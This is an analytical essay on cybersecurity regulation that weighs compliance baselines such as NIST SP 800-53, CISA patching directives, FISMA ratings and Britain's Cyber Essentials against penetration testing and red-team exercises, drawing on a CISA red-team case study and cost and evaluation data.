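# The case for keeping compliance baselines alongside adversarial security testing

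## What baselines and adversarial tests are, and why some want to drop the first

Organisations that hold sensitive data usually have to convince a regulator, customer, insurer or ministry that they protect it. They can follow a fixed list of security measures and have an outsider check that they did. They can also invite skilled people to break in and see how far they get. Invited attackers often succeed against organisations that have followed every item on their list, so some people conclude that the lists waste effort and that testing should replace them.

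A compliance baseline is a fixed minimum set of controls that every organisation in some group must have in place, such as all federal agencies or all suppliers to a defence ministry. A control is a single security measure that an authority can require and a checker can verify.

### A patching rule, from text to evidence

Software makers release patches, which are updates that close security flaws, and attackers look for machines without them. The US government's control on patching is SI-2, and its current wording appears in *System and Information Integrity*, a page from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. SI-2 requires an organisation to find, report and correct flaws in its systems. The organisation must test updates before installing them, install the security-relevant ones within a set time of their release, and make all of this part of how it manages changes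 to its systems.

The text leaves the time limit blank for each organisation to fill in. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi chose 30 days, according to its *SI-2 Flaw Remediation*. The blank is there because patching involves a trade-off, which NIST, the US standards agency that writes these controls, described when it revised the patching rules in August 2025. Fast patching gives attackers less time but raises the risk that a poorly tested update disrupts operations, while thorough testing lowers that risk but gives attackers more time. A hospital and an online shop might sensibly choose different limits.

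Suppose an organisation has chosen 30 days as its limit for installing patches. It can make an attestation, a formal statement that it meets the requirement. This takes little effort, and its reliability depends largely on the signer's honesty and knowledge and the penalty for a false statement. Or it can undergo an audit, an outside check of whether required controls exist and operate. An auditor would typically ask for the written policy stating the 30-day limit, an inventory of machines, a report from a tool that records which updates each machine has, and a sample of work tickets showing when each patch was released and installed. If 38 of 40 sampled patches were installed on time, a second auditor looking at the same tickets should get the same count.

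An organisation can also meet this rule only on paper, without lying. The inventory may omit a contractor's laptop or an old server that nobody documented. In a May 2026 Nextgov commentary, *Why compliance alone doesn’t make federal networks secure*, Alison King of the security company Forescout describes agencies that do not know everything that connects to their networks, so enforcement looks complete but misses large parts of the network. A technician may close a ticket after starting an installation that never finished. Managers may fill in the blank with 180 days, or exempt the systems that are hardest to patch. A careful auditor catches some of this, for instance by scanning the network instead of trusting the inventory. But even an honest pass on patching does not show whether the organisation is protected against dangers that patches do not address, such as a stolen password.

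### The catalogue behind the baselines

SI-2 is one entry in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which practitioners call SP 800-53. The catalogue is nearly 500 pages long and groups its controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk. Each entry has a base control, a discussion, lists of related controls and references, and often enhancements that add strength or detail for systems that need more protection. Many entries have blanks like the one in SI-2. US law and policy make the controls mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors run for agencies. Designated national security systems fall under separate rules, and private firms may use the catalogue voluntarily.

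Agencies start from one of three security baselines rather than the whole catalogue. Ross and Pillitteri set these out in a companion volume, SP 800-53B, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, meaning roughly how much harm a breach would do. The patching control is in all three, according to Open Security Architecture's *SI-02 Flaw Remediation*, an independent copy of the entry. Organisations then tailor the baseline to their circumstances.

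Organisations that share the same circumstances can write an overlay, a ready-made adaptation of the controls to one technology, sector or type of mission. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* explains that an overlay may add, change or remove controls and may set values that the controls leave open. The result can be stricter or looser than the original baseline. For example, an overlay for electricity companies could set one patching deadline for control-room computers and another for office machines.

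NIST is also preparing overlays for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including security controls for AI developers. (The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order on terminology.) The components to protect include model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The latest text on the project's page is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, so the overlay for developers is still a plan.

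### Breaking in on purpose

Adversarial testing covers penetration tests and red-team exercises. A penetration test is an authorised attempt, limited in time and scope, to find and exploit weaknesses in a system. In the standard method NIST describes, testers have full knowledge of how the system works. They study it, list its likely weaknesses and try to exploit them, under rules of engagement that all parties agree on beforehand.

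People often confuse penetration testing with vulnerability scanning. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes a list of security controls, a scan searches automatically for known flaws and stops there, while a penetration tester goes on to exploit them to learn how far an intruder could get and which data or business processes would be affected.

A red-team exercise is an authorised imitation of a particular kind of attacker pursuing a goal, and it also tests whether the defenders notice. The goal might be to reach the payroll database. A red team does not need to find every hole, because one route is enough, and the route may run through people: NIST mentions email, telephone calls and looking over someone's shoulder. Take the organisation with the 30-day rule and one forgotten, unpatched server. A penetration tester whose brief covers that server would probably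 exploit it and write it up. A red team might never touch it, having talked an employee into giving up a password, and its report would dwell on whether anyone raised an alarm. (For AI models the word has another meaning: red-teaming a model means trying to elicit harmful behaviour from it.)

A test result is called clean when the testers find nothing or fail to reach their goal. Clean results are hard to interpret because the defences may be good, or the testers may have been inexperienced, short of time, or barred from the part of the network that contains the vulnerability.

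Baselines and tests overlap more than the debate suggests, because SP 800-53 includes testing among its controls. Penetration testing is control CA-8, and red-team exercises are an enhancement of it. Open Security Architecture lists testing by an independent team in the high-impact baseline but doesn't list red-team exercises in any baseline. So an auditor can fault an agency for not having an independent team test a high-impact system. A hybrid regime is a set of rules that requires a compliance baseline and either adversarial testing or some other judgment of actual performance. Several current proposals would impose such regimes on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which laws usually define by computing power or spending.

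### Rules about means, results and management

Regulators faced a similar choice long before computer security became a public concern. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A means-based rule (they call it technology-based) prescribes what the firm does, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as an emissions limit, and leaves the method open. A management-based rule prescribes planning. The firm must study the hazards, write procedures, monitor them, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. In food safety, one of their examples, US rules require a meat plant to identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, and act when a reading passes the limit.

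In their analysis, the best type of rule depends on how much firms differ and how easily results can be measured. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and require everyone to use it. If the regulator can cheaply measure the result or a close proxy, a performance-based rule is usually better value, because each firm will find its own cheapest way to comply. The argument for management-based rules is strongest where firms differ widely and results are hard to measure. A familiar weakness of these rules is that a firm can write a plan and not follow it. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but did not require them to carry out the plans.

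Coglianese and Lazer wrote about food, chemical accidents and pollution, but their scheme extends fairly well to security. A patching deadline that the government fixes for everyone is a means-based rule. SI-2 leaves the deadline blank, which makes it closer to a management-based rule. The organisation sets its own limit and shows that it keeps to it, much as the meat plant does. Most baselines mix the two kinds of rule, so "checklist" describes only part of what is in them.

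Adversarial tests also fit the category of results, though less neatly. The result that matters is that real attackers fail. A regulator can hardly measure that directly, because a serious attack on any one organisation is rare and a successful one may go unnoticed, so a test serves as a substitute. A law that forbade an organisation to hold customer data unless a hired team had tried and failed to reach it would be performance-based. A law that only requires a yearly test is management-based, because the organisation complies whatever the testers find.

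Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether organisations are similar enough to benefit from a common baseline. The second is whether test results track real resistance to attack closely enough to measure it.

### The case against checklists

In a September 2026 CyberScoop commentary, *Why federal cyber defense demands an offense-driven mindset*, Anthony Pillitiere recalls leading IT and security for a specialised US defence unit. The unit had followed every item in the Pentagon's configuration guides, passed every audit and kept immaculate documentation. It did well overall when a red team assessed it, but the team still found weaknesses that an attacker could have used immediately. Pillitiere concluded that "it is much easier to be compliant than secure."

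The reasoning around the anecdote is stronger than the anecdote itself. Scanners produce enormous lists of flaws, each with a severity score. Staff start with the most severe and often run out of time and money before they reach the moderate and minor ones. Attackers instead combine minor flaws with a stolen password, and a score that rates flaws one at a time cannot reveal the combination. Managers meanwhile count patches applied and tickets closed because those are easy to count, which Pillitiere compares to Robert McNamara's reliance on statistics in the Vietnam War. AI has also shortened the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers, so a 90-day patching cycle now leaves a system exposed for most of the period that matters. King adds that if superiors judge an agency by a dashboard, the agency will work on turning the dashboard green.

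A defender of baselines should accept nearly all of this. A control can pass inspection and still stop nobody. The defence unit is not the only example, since a red team from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, went unnoticed inside a federal agency. But the anecdote concerns one unnamed unit at an unstated date, and it doesn't show how a similar unit with no checklist would have fared against the same team. The author also has a commercial interest. CyberScoop labels the piece as sponsored, and its author profile, *Anthony "TonyP" Pillitiere*, identifies the writer as a 21-year Air Force veteran who co-founded Horizon3, an automated penetration testing company.

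Pillitiere asked whether the red team could come back in three months to check the fixes. The testers laughed, because the unit lacked the budget and the red team lacked the people. The unit had learned that it had vulnerabilities but could not get the same team to confirm that it had fixed them.

Pillitiere proposes automating the attacks, arguing that a yearly manual test gives an organisation confidence for one day and leaves it guessing for the rest of the year. The commentary cites a National Security Agency programme for defence suppliers in which software completed 28,282 penetration tests at 822 organisations over 223,833 hours. This averages about 34 tests per organisation and eight hours per test, far more testing than human teams could provide at an affordable price. The organisations closed 71% of critical findings within 30 days. These results weaken the objection that testing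 must always be scarce and expensive, but they do not show how many break-ins the programme prevented. The number of holes closed is still a measure of activity, although it is a better one than the number of patches installed if a retest confirms each closure.

Some of this thinking has become policy. In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, replaced its old procedure for managing security risk, which it described as "overly reliant on static checklists." MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the old procedure. The replacement still keeps controls, and its ten principles include identifying and tracking the controls that matter most and testing against realistic threats. King also credits compliance frameworks with providing structure and accountability,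 and Pillitiere quotes a colleague who calls compliance the baseline.

The published critics mostly want organisations to give checklists less weight. The argument for dropping them entirely also assumes that security budgets are fixed, so any time spent assembling evidence for an auditor takes time away from finding vulnerabilities. Many security staff would recognise this trade-off from their own work, so the argument deserves a proper answer.

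### Seven claims

The answer on behalf of baselines consists of four claims.

- Coverage: an authority can apply a baseline to thousands of organisations, including small ones that no red team will ever visit.
- Comparability: everyone answers the same questions, so a buyer or regulator can set one organisation beside another, or beside itself a year earlier.
- Enforceability: a specific requirement gives a court or a contracting officer something to hold an organisation to. Whether a patch went in within 30 days is a matter of fact, and whether security was "adequate" is a matter for expert witnesses.
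- Cost: checking a control takes less money and less scarce skill than staging a break-in.

Alongside them stand three doubts about red-team results.

- Variance: two competent teams may attack the same system and find different things, so the result depends partly on who came.
- Scope: a test covers the systems, methods and weeks that the parties agreed on, and real attackers have agreed to nothing.
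- Reproducibility: nobody can rerun the exercise to confirm it, because by then the system has changed and the defenders have learned from the first attempt.

None of the seven is obvious. Wide coverage is worth little if the controls do not keep attackers out, and comparable scores may reflect only paperwork. A legal duty matters if somebody enforces it. Auditors may disagree with one another as much as red teams do, and automation could weaken both the cost claim and the doubt about reproducibility. The three doubts matter most when a red team finds no way in, which is the result an organisation would want to show its regulator. If the team does get in, the hole is real, however variable the testers and however narrow their brief.

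## The CISA red team that went unnoticed in a federal agency

In early 2023 a red team from CISA broke into a large US civilian agency without warning its security staff. They learned of the exercise five months in, when the team told them. CISA published an account in July 2024 with the agency's cooperation, but did not name it. The exercise was part of SILENTSHIELD, a programme in which the team first imitates hackers working for a foreign state, then works with the defenders on what they missed. This exercise lasted about eight months, including three of joint work.

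### Two ways in

The team first got in through a public web server with a known flaw in its Oracle business software, which the agency had left unpatched for three months. The server was in a part of the network that ran Solaris, a Unix operating system. The team eventually controlled that entire part, including sensitive databases, but could not move from it into the agency's Windows network because it had no passwords that worked there.

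Meanwhile, the team sent deceptive emails to employees who dealt regularly with the public. One employee opened the attack program, which gave the team access to a Windows workstation. On a shared drive, the team found a file, left by a former employee, that listed the names and passwords of several privileged accounts in plain text. It used those accounts to gain full control of the Windows domain, the central system that decides who may log in to what. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The team then followed the agency's network connections to other federal organisations and got into a computer at one of them.

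CISA states that the defenders did not detect the red team during the first phase, although some staff noticed signs of the intrusion. Administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the Solaris machines, but the security operations centre did not know about their work. Forensic staff wrote a report on the web server breach but did not trace where the intruders went next. Soon after getting in, the red team told a few trusted contacts about the unpatched server. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never examined the affected servers thoroughly. After meeting its goals, the team switched to more varied and often cruder methods to attract attention. At the five-month mark, it still saw no sign of an active investigation.

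### Weaknesses that the catalogue already covered

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, had a control for each of the main weaknesses that let the team in and helped it spread. The last column gives a check that could have revealed each weakness beforehand.

| Weakness | Control and what it requires | A routine check |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw on a public server, unpatched for three months | SI-2: install security updates within a set time | Scan the server and compare dates |
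| Weak passwords on privileged accounts | IA-5: reject common or compromised passwords | Test stored passwords against a list of common ones |
| Plaintext passwords in a file on an open drive | IA-5: protect passwords from disclosure | Search shared drives |
| Two administrator passwords unchanged for over eight years | IA-5: change passwords at set times or after set events | Read the date of the last change |
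| The same two accounts outside the identity management system | AC-2: approve, monitor and review accounts | Compare the two lists of accounts |

All three controls are in even the low-impact baseline. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the catalogue has more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and almost any weakness can be matched to one afterwards. The last column is a harder test. Four of the five checks need only ordinary administrative access and no hacking skill, and two competent people should get the same answer. The password file is the exception, because someone has to think of searching old shared drives and then recognise what they find.

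The controls leave some values for each agency to set, including the interval for changing passwords. If an agency had set a 90-day limit under SI-2, a three-month-old flaw would have been roughly within it. CISA does not report what limits this agency had chosen, so although nobody had done the work, the agency may not have broken a written rule.

Fixing only one of these weaknesses would probably not have kept the team out. Patching the web server would have closed the Solaris route but left the email route open. Without the password file, the team could have tried the several Windows service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people) that had weak passwords. If all five weaknesses had been fixed, the team would still have had months to look for slower and riskier routes, though we can only guess whether it would have found one.

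There is some direct evidence that the basics worked where the agency had them. Its identity management system blocked two common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The team got around the system partly by using accounts that nobody had enrolled in it, a gap that AC-2 is meant to close, and partly by taking over the sessions of staff who had already logged in, which full enrolment would not have prevented. The team had also cracked the password for one account, but some Solaris machines had a newer password for it, so the team had to find another account before it could get full privileges on them.

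The repairs also closely resembled a baseline. The agency deleted more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary, started changing the passwords on the others, and began applying the Pentagon's configuration guides, which Pillitiere's unit had also followed. It also rebuilt whole groups of servers from scratch. The requirements had existed for years, and the red team's contribution was to get this work done.

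### Why nobody noticed

CISA drew 16 numbered findings from the exercise, none of them devoted to patching or password strength. It mentions weak credentials in the finding about partner organisations, and otherwise lists them separately, among problems that a traditional penetration test can uncover. By a rough count, six of the 16 describe missing restrictions, such as poor separation between parts of the network or no process for approving new software. The other ten concern how staff collected logs, monitored the network, investigated incidents and divided up the work.

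One afternoon a bug in one of the team's tools sent 8 GB of continuous traffic through the network, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. SP 800-53 covers this too. SI-4 requires system monitoring, and an enhancement in the moderate and high baselines extends it to unusual outbound traffic. But an auditor who checked for monitoring tools would have found them installed and running. The agency's antivirus and similar software even caught several of the team's programs, including the one in the first email, but reviewing those alerts was not always part of the daily routine. A good auditor might have found the unread alerts by sampling them. It is much harder to see how an audit could have shown that the tools would miss an unfamiliar intruder, and this is the best argument for adversarial testing.

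The agency was already doing some testing, however. CISA reports that the defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, and that a new team with different methods evaded nearly all of their detection. Repeated success in the internal exercises would therefore have been weak evidence that the defenders could detect an unfamiliar attacker.

The route into the partner organisation is another reason not to rely on audits alone. CISA says that regular assessments and audits rarely identify or test such routes, because of network ownership, legal agreements and limited disclosure by vendors. SP 800-53 requires an agency to approve and document its connections to other organisations, but an approved connection can still be an attack path if the partner has weak passwords, as this one did. A hired tester would often face the same legal limits, whereas CISA has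 statutory authority to look for weaknesses across federal systems with or without an agency's permission.

The claim that missing basics caused most of the failure therefore holds up fairly well for how the team got in and took control, but it is a poor explanation of why the team stayed hidden for five months.

### Deadlines for flaws that attackers use

CISA sets some of the patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies through binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders. In November 2021, *BOD 22-01* set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue if it has a number in the public register of flaws, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. Agencies then have two weeks by default to fix it, or six months if its number dates from before 2021. CISA can change these deadlines when the risk is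 grave. It grants no waivers, and an agency that cannot fix a machine in time must take it off the network.

Like Pillitiere, CISA regards severity scores as an incomplete guide to which flaws attackers will use. It reports that attackers have publicly exploited less than 4% of all known flaws, but that 42% of those were in use on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. The directive therefore tells agencies to start with the flaws attackers are using.

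The two-week limit would not have kept this red team out, because CISA added the Oracle flaw to the catalogue on 2 February 2023, after the team had already used it. Some lag is unavoidable in a list that requires evidence of exploitation. An older directive, BOD 19-02, already covered critical and high-severity flaws that CISA's scans found on internet-facing systems, but CISA does not report whether its scans had picked up this server.

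CISA's own figures suggest that the catalogue sped up repairs. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that by 2023 agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of catalogued flaws, and the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. State and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service could see the same catalogue but didn't have to follow it, and their share fell by 31%. The difference is what one would expect if compulsion matters, though the two groups differ in other ways and CISA was assessing its own programme. Catalogued flaws were also repaired nine days faster on average than others, and 36 days faster if they faced the internet. Part of that may be because a flaw must have a known remedy to enter the catalogue. These figures don't measure break-ins, and the evidence on which controls reduce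 incidents comes from other sources, including Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme.

The order also has little force behind it. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress under BOD 22-01 but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. A more recent directive on cloud settings shows what can follow. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had not put all the mandatory settings in place by the June 2025 deadline, and that 78 were still short in February 2026. The gaps included multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The inspector general who did the count concluded that CISA lacks the power to compel agencies. The figures overstate how little agencies did, because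 an agency that missed a single setting counted as a failure, but they still show that making a baseline mandatory does not ensure that agencies put it in place. No red-team programme could have produced these figures, because they depend on asking 102 organisations the same questions.

In June 2026 CISA replaced both patching directives with BOD 26-04 (CISA, 2026). Deadlines now depend on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that rates worst on all four. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Infosecurity Magazine) adds that some low-risk flaws can wait until a system's next major upgrade. Agencies had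 180 days to prepare, so the new rules start on 7 December 2026, the date FedRAMP (2026) also set for cloud providers. Agencies already face deadlines of a few days. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such order for PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

For the most dangerous flaws, the new directive also requires agencies to check whether an intruder got in before the flaw was patched. The agency tested in SILENTSHIELD skipped that step in 2023, when it patched the web server but did not remove the red team's access.

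### What a federal security rating measures

It would help to know whether auditors had passed this agency. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of every agency's security programme each year, usually by its inspector general. Evaluators use the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which the White House budget office (OMB) and the council of inspectors general (CIGIE) developed together. The 25 metrics for fiscal 2025, 20 core and five supplemental, cover ten domains and six broad functions, according to the environmental agency's inspector general (EPA OIG, 2026). Evaluators rate each metric on a five-level maturity scale. An agency must reach the fourth level, "managed and measurable", to count as effective, as HHS OIG explains for the health department.

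Roughly, an agency at the third level has a procedure and follows it consistently, and an agency at the fourth also measures how well the procedure works. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, these levels mostly assess management. They do not measure whether an attacker would get in, although evaluators can include tests. The title of NARA OIG's *Management Alert* refers to internal penetration testing in the National Archives' 2026 audit.

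Many agencies fail their FISMA evaluations. CIGIE (2024) found that about 60% had an effective programme, a share that barely moved from fiscal 2020 to 2023. Large agencies do worse. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reviewed 23 large civilian agencies, and according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*, evaluators had rated 18 of them not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022. In fiscal 2025, the health department failed for the sixth year running. The environmental agency passed that year, reaching the fourth level on 19 of its 25 metrics, but EPA OIG still listed deficiencies in preventing data loss, managing suppliers and training staff. The tax service failed for fiscal 2026. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* that six of seven sampled systems had critical flaws still open after the required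 30 days, a problem similar to the one with the SILENTSHIELD web server.

CISA does not name the SILENTSHIELD agency or give its rating. The exercise is weak evidence that compliant organisations are easy to break into, because nobody outside knows whether this one was compliant. A failing grade would be no surprise, given the ratings of large agencies around that time. Auditors may also have reported the old passwords years before without anyone acting on them. Even agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics behind the ratings were not useful, and GAO recommended that the budget office improve them.

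### An infrastructure operator that knew about the flaw

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, which CISA published in November 2024, gives a similar account of an exercise that a critical infrastructure operator had requested. It ran for about three months. The team emailed 13 employees, and one ran two of its attack programs, but a technical control that the team had not known about stopped both. The team then found an old, unpatched service and, on the same server, a remote-access tool that an earlier round of outside security testing had apparently left behind. The team got in through that tool, so the earlier testing had itself created a weakness. The rest of the exercise resembled the federal one. The team found a valid password in plain text on a shared drive and controlled the Windows domain about two weeks after getting in, though it never found a path to the network that held the industrial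 equipment.

These defenders did better. After CISA notified them of the flaw, they hunted for intruders, detected much of the activity on their Linux machines, and over several weeks reduced the red team's access to four of those machines. Since the warning came from the attackers, it is hard to know what the defenders would have caught on their own.

The two accounts fit the idea that red teams often succeed because basic security measures are missing, but they are only two, and CISA chose which exercises to publish. In the second, the operator's own security staff had found and reported the flaw before the red team arrived, but leadership had given it low priority after misjudging how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do. Neither audits nor tests solve that problem, though a binding deadline would at least have made leaving the flaw open a recorded rule violation.

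## Cyber Essentials in Britain: wide coverage at low cost

Both American exercises involved organisations important enough to warrant a government red team. Most organisations are much smaller, and since June 2014 Britain has had a compliance baseline they can afford, a certification scheme called Cyber Essentials. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, owns the scheme. A company called IASME runs it and licenses other security companies to assess applicants.

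The scheme began with attacks on several large organisations. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (November 2024), NCSC official Anne W recalls that the agency's forerunner investigated them and judged that capable attackers had used fairly ordinary techniques in each one, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped them. Chris Ensor's introduction to the NCSC's 2025 brochure *Cyber Essentials* adds that people outside the agency suggested many more controls. Officials checked each one against a single scenario, an attack over the internet with publicly known tools. They kept the original five, partly because every addition would have made certification harder and more expensive.

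The five groups of controls are:

- Firewalls: outsiders can reach only the network services that the organisation needs to expose.
- Secure configuration: computers and network devices run only the services their job requires.
- User access control: each account belongs to an authorised person and opens only what that person needs.
- Malware protection: devices block known malicious programs and untrusted software.
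- Security update management: staff install security patches within 14 days of release.

At the basic level, an organisation fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers and supporting documents. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five groups but adds hands-on checks. The testing company Intertek NTA's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Component Pricing* (2026) lists these as an external scan and an on-site review of workstations. Neither level includes an attempt to break in, and both certificates last a year.

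The NCSC put the failure rate at 1.1% and falling. Applicants get a free preparation tool and often advice from their assessor, so many probably fix their problems before they submit. The low rate could also mean that a questionnaire is easy to pass. The rules became stricter in April 2026. According to DigitalXRAID's *Cyber Essentials 2026 update*, applicants now fail outright for some lapses in installing security updates, and the marking of multifactor authentication also changed.

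### Price and reach

Forensic Control (2026), which sells the certification, listed the basic fee in July 2026 as £320 for firms with fewer than ten users and £440 for those with up to 49. Bradbury's *GCloud 14 Pricing* (2024) gave the same two fees, along with £500 for medium-sized organisations and £600 for large ones. Cyber Essentials Plus costs more, and its price varies by supplier. Forensic Control charges the smallest firms £1,350, and the guide prices in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cyber Essentials vs. Cyber Essentials Plus* run from £1,499 to £2,999. All prices exclude VAT.

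Besides the fee, an organisation may have to replace old machines or pay someone to reconfigure its network. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the research company Pye Tait carried out for Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), cites survey estimates of the total cost. The certificate counts below come from government data that CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares with the number of British firms with employees.

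| Employees | Basic fee | Average total cost | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | £320 | £1,894 | 16,555 | 1.4% |
| 10 to 49 | £440 | £4,741 | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| 50 to 249 | £500 | £6,267 | 9,151 | 24% |
| 250 or more | £600 | £31,459 | 4,302 | 52% |

Penetration testers usually charge by the day. At an illustrative £1,000 a day, a five-day test would cost £5,000, more than 15 times the smallest firms' basic fee and nearly four times what Forensic Control charges them for Plus. The gap in total cost is harder to judge because a firm that hires testers also has to pay to fix what they find, and Cyber Essentials would require some of the same fixes.

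Cyber Essentials issued 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, about 71% of them to organisations with fewer than 50 employees. Of the successful applications, 15,185 went on to Cyber Essentials Plus. By comparison, the National Security Agency's automated testing programme, which is unusually large for adversarial testing, had reached 822 defence suppliers.

Coverage is thin across the whole economy, though. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported in October 2024 that fewer than 1% of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate. CyberSmart's percentages are higher because they exclude businesses without employees. They are also somewhat too high, because one organisation can hold several certificates and because some certificates belong to charities and public bodies, which are not in the count of firms. Even so, about half of large employers take part,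 compared with almost none of the smallest. A baseline can cover everyone, but a largely voluntary one mostly covers organisations with a reason to join. Only 29% of applicants in the year to June 2026 cited a requirement from a customer, regulator, insurer, grant or contract, though many of the others probably felt pressure from customers too.

The government is now trying to spread the scheme through supply chains. DSIT (2026) describes a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge whose signatories promise, among other things, to require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers.

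### What the evaluation found

Between October and December 2023, Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and a comparison group of 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders in more depth. The certificate holders were not a random sample, because IASME and the certification bodies passed on the invitations. For the comparison group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. The analysts weighted the comparison group to resemble certificate holders in size and location, but they could not match individual organisations on anything else.

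Cyber Essentials appeared to be the only outside assurance of security for 53% of its users, and for 66% of those with fewer than ten staff. These respondents had ticked "none" on a list of other schemes and standards, so a few may have hired penetration testers without mentioning it. Among organisations that had never been certified, 72% used none of the other schemes either. If penetration tests replaced Cyber Essentials, most of the small firms in the scheme would be unlikely to spend several times its fee on a test, and would probably have no outside check.

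Most of the evaluation's other figures measure opinion. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% thought the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. But organisations that had never been certified were almost as likely as users to feel protected against a common, unsophisticated attack (92% compared with 97%), and they were more likely to call themselves "very confident". DSIT attributes this to overconfidence among the uncertified. That is plausible, since about half of the users interviewed said that certification had exposed weaknesses they had not known about. But if confidence is that unreliable among uncertified organisations, users' confidence is weak evidence that the scheme protects them.

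Users also thought they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. When asked how fully they would have done so, on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 for the five groups. Taken literally, these scores mean the scheme made little difference, though the interviews suggest it mattered in at least some cases. One large business said the scheme drew its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Two organisations, however, described the self-assessment as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

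Some evidence supports the claim that a baseline makes organisations easier to compare. Users who vetted suppliers estimated that a basic certificate saved them an average of 58 minutes per supplier, out of about four and a half hours, and a Plus certificate 84 minutes. Some suppliers saw no saving, because their customers sent the same long questionnaire regardless. The evaluation also covered 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five groups of controls. An organisation can apparently meet a management standard, in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, and still lack basic controls.

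The evaluation did not try to count successful attacks because, its designers said, attacks may be infrequent and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. Among surveyed users who relied on the scheme to manage their suppliers, 8% said incidents had fallen, 35% said they had not and 57% could not tell.

### The 92% figure

The best-known figure about Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, cited it as proof that the scheme works when she announced the evaluation in October 2024, in a speech that appears in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. Anne W says the figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance included with the certificate.

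That policy covers up to £25,000. An organisation qualifies if it is based in the UK, has a turnover under £20 million, has certified all of its operations and opts in. In the evaluation's survey, 55% of users said they had taken the insurance. According to DSIT, an earlier version of the statistic, 80% fewer claims in 2022, came from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92% figure presumably comes from a similar comparison, but Anne W describes the comparison group only as organisations without certification and doesn't give the number of policies or claims.

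Holding the policy constant removes differences in what the insurance covers, but it does not make the firms alike. Neither Anne W nor DSIT mentions adjusting for size, industry, how much sensitive data a firm holds or how good its security was beforehand. Firms that apply for a security certificate probably take security more seriously to begin with. Uncertified firms also have to seek out the insurance that certified firms get free, and those that do may be the ones that expect to need it.

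Claims are also an imperfect count of incidents. A firm that never chose its free policy may forget it has one. Another may have better cover elsewhere. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* states that certificate holders cannot claim on two policies and can opt out of the free one.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much selection could matter. Suppose that 2.5% of uncertified firms claim each year and 0.2% of certified firms do, a rate 92% lower. Suppose also that the certified firms are more careful, so that only 1.25% of them would have claimed without the scheme, half the uncertified rate. The scheme has then cut their rate from 1.25% to 0.2%, a fall of 84%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

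| Certified firms' yearly risk without the scheme | Scheme's own effect | Claims avoided per 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (same as uncertified firms) | 92% | 23 |
| 1.25% (half) | 84% | 10.5 |
| 0.625% (a quarter) | 68% | about 4 |
| 0.2% (8% of the usual risk) | none | 0 |

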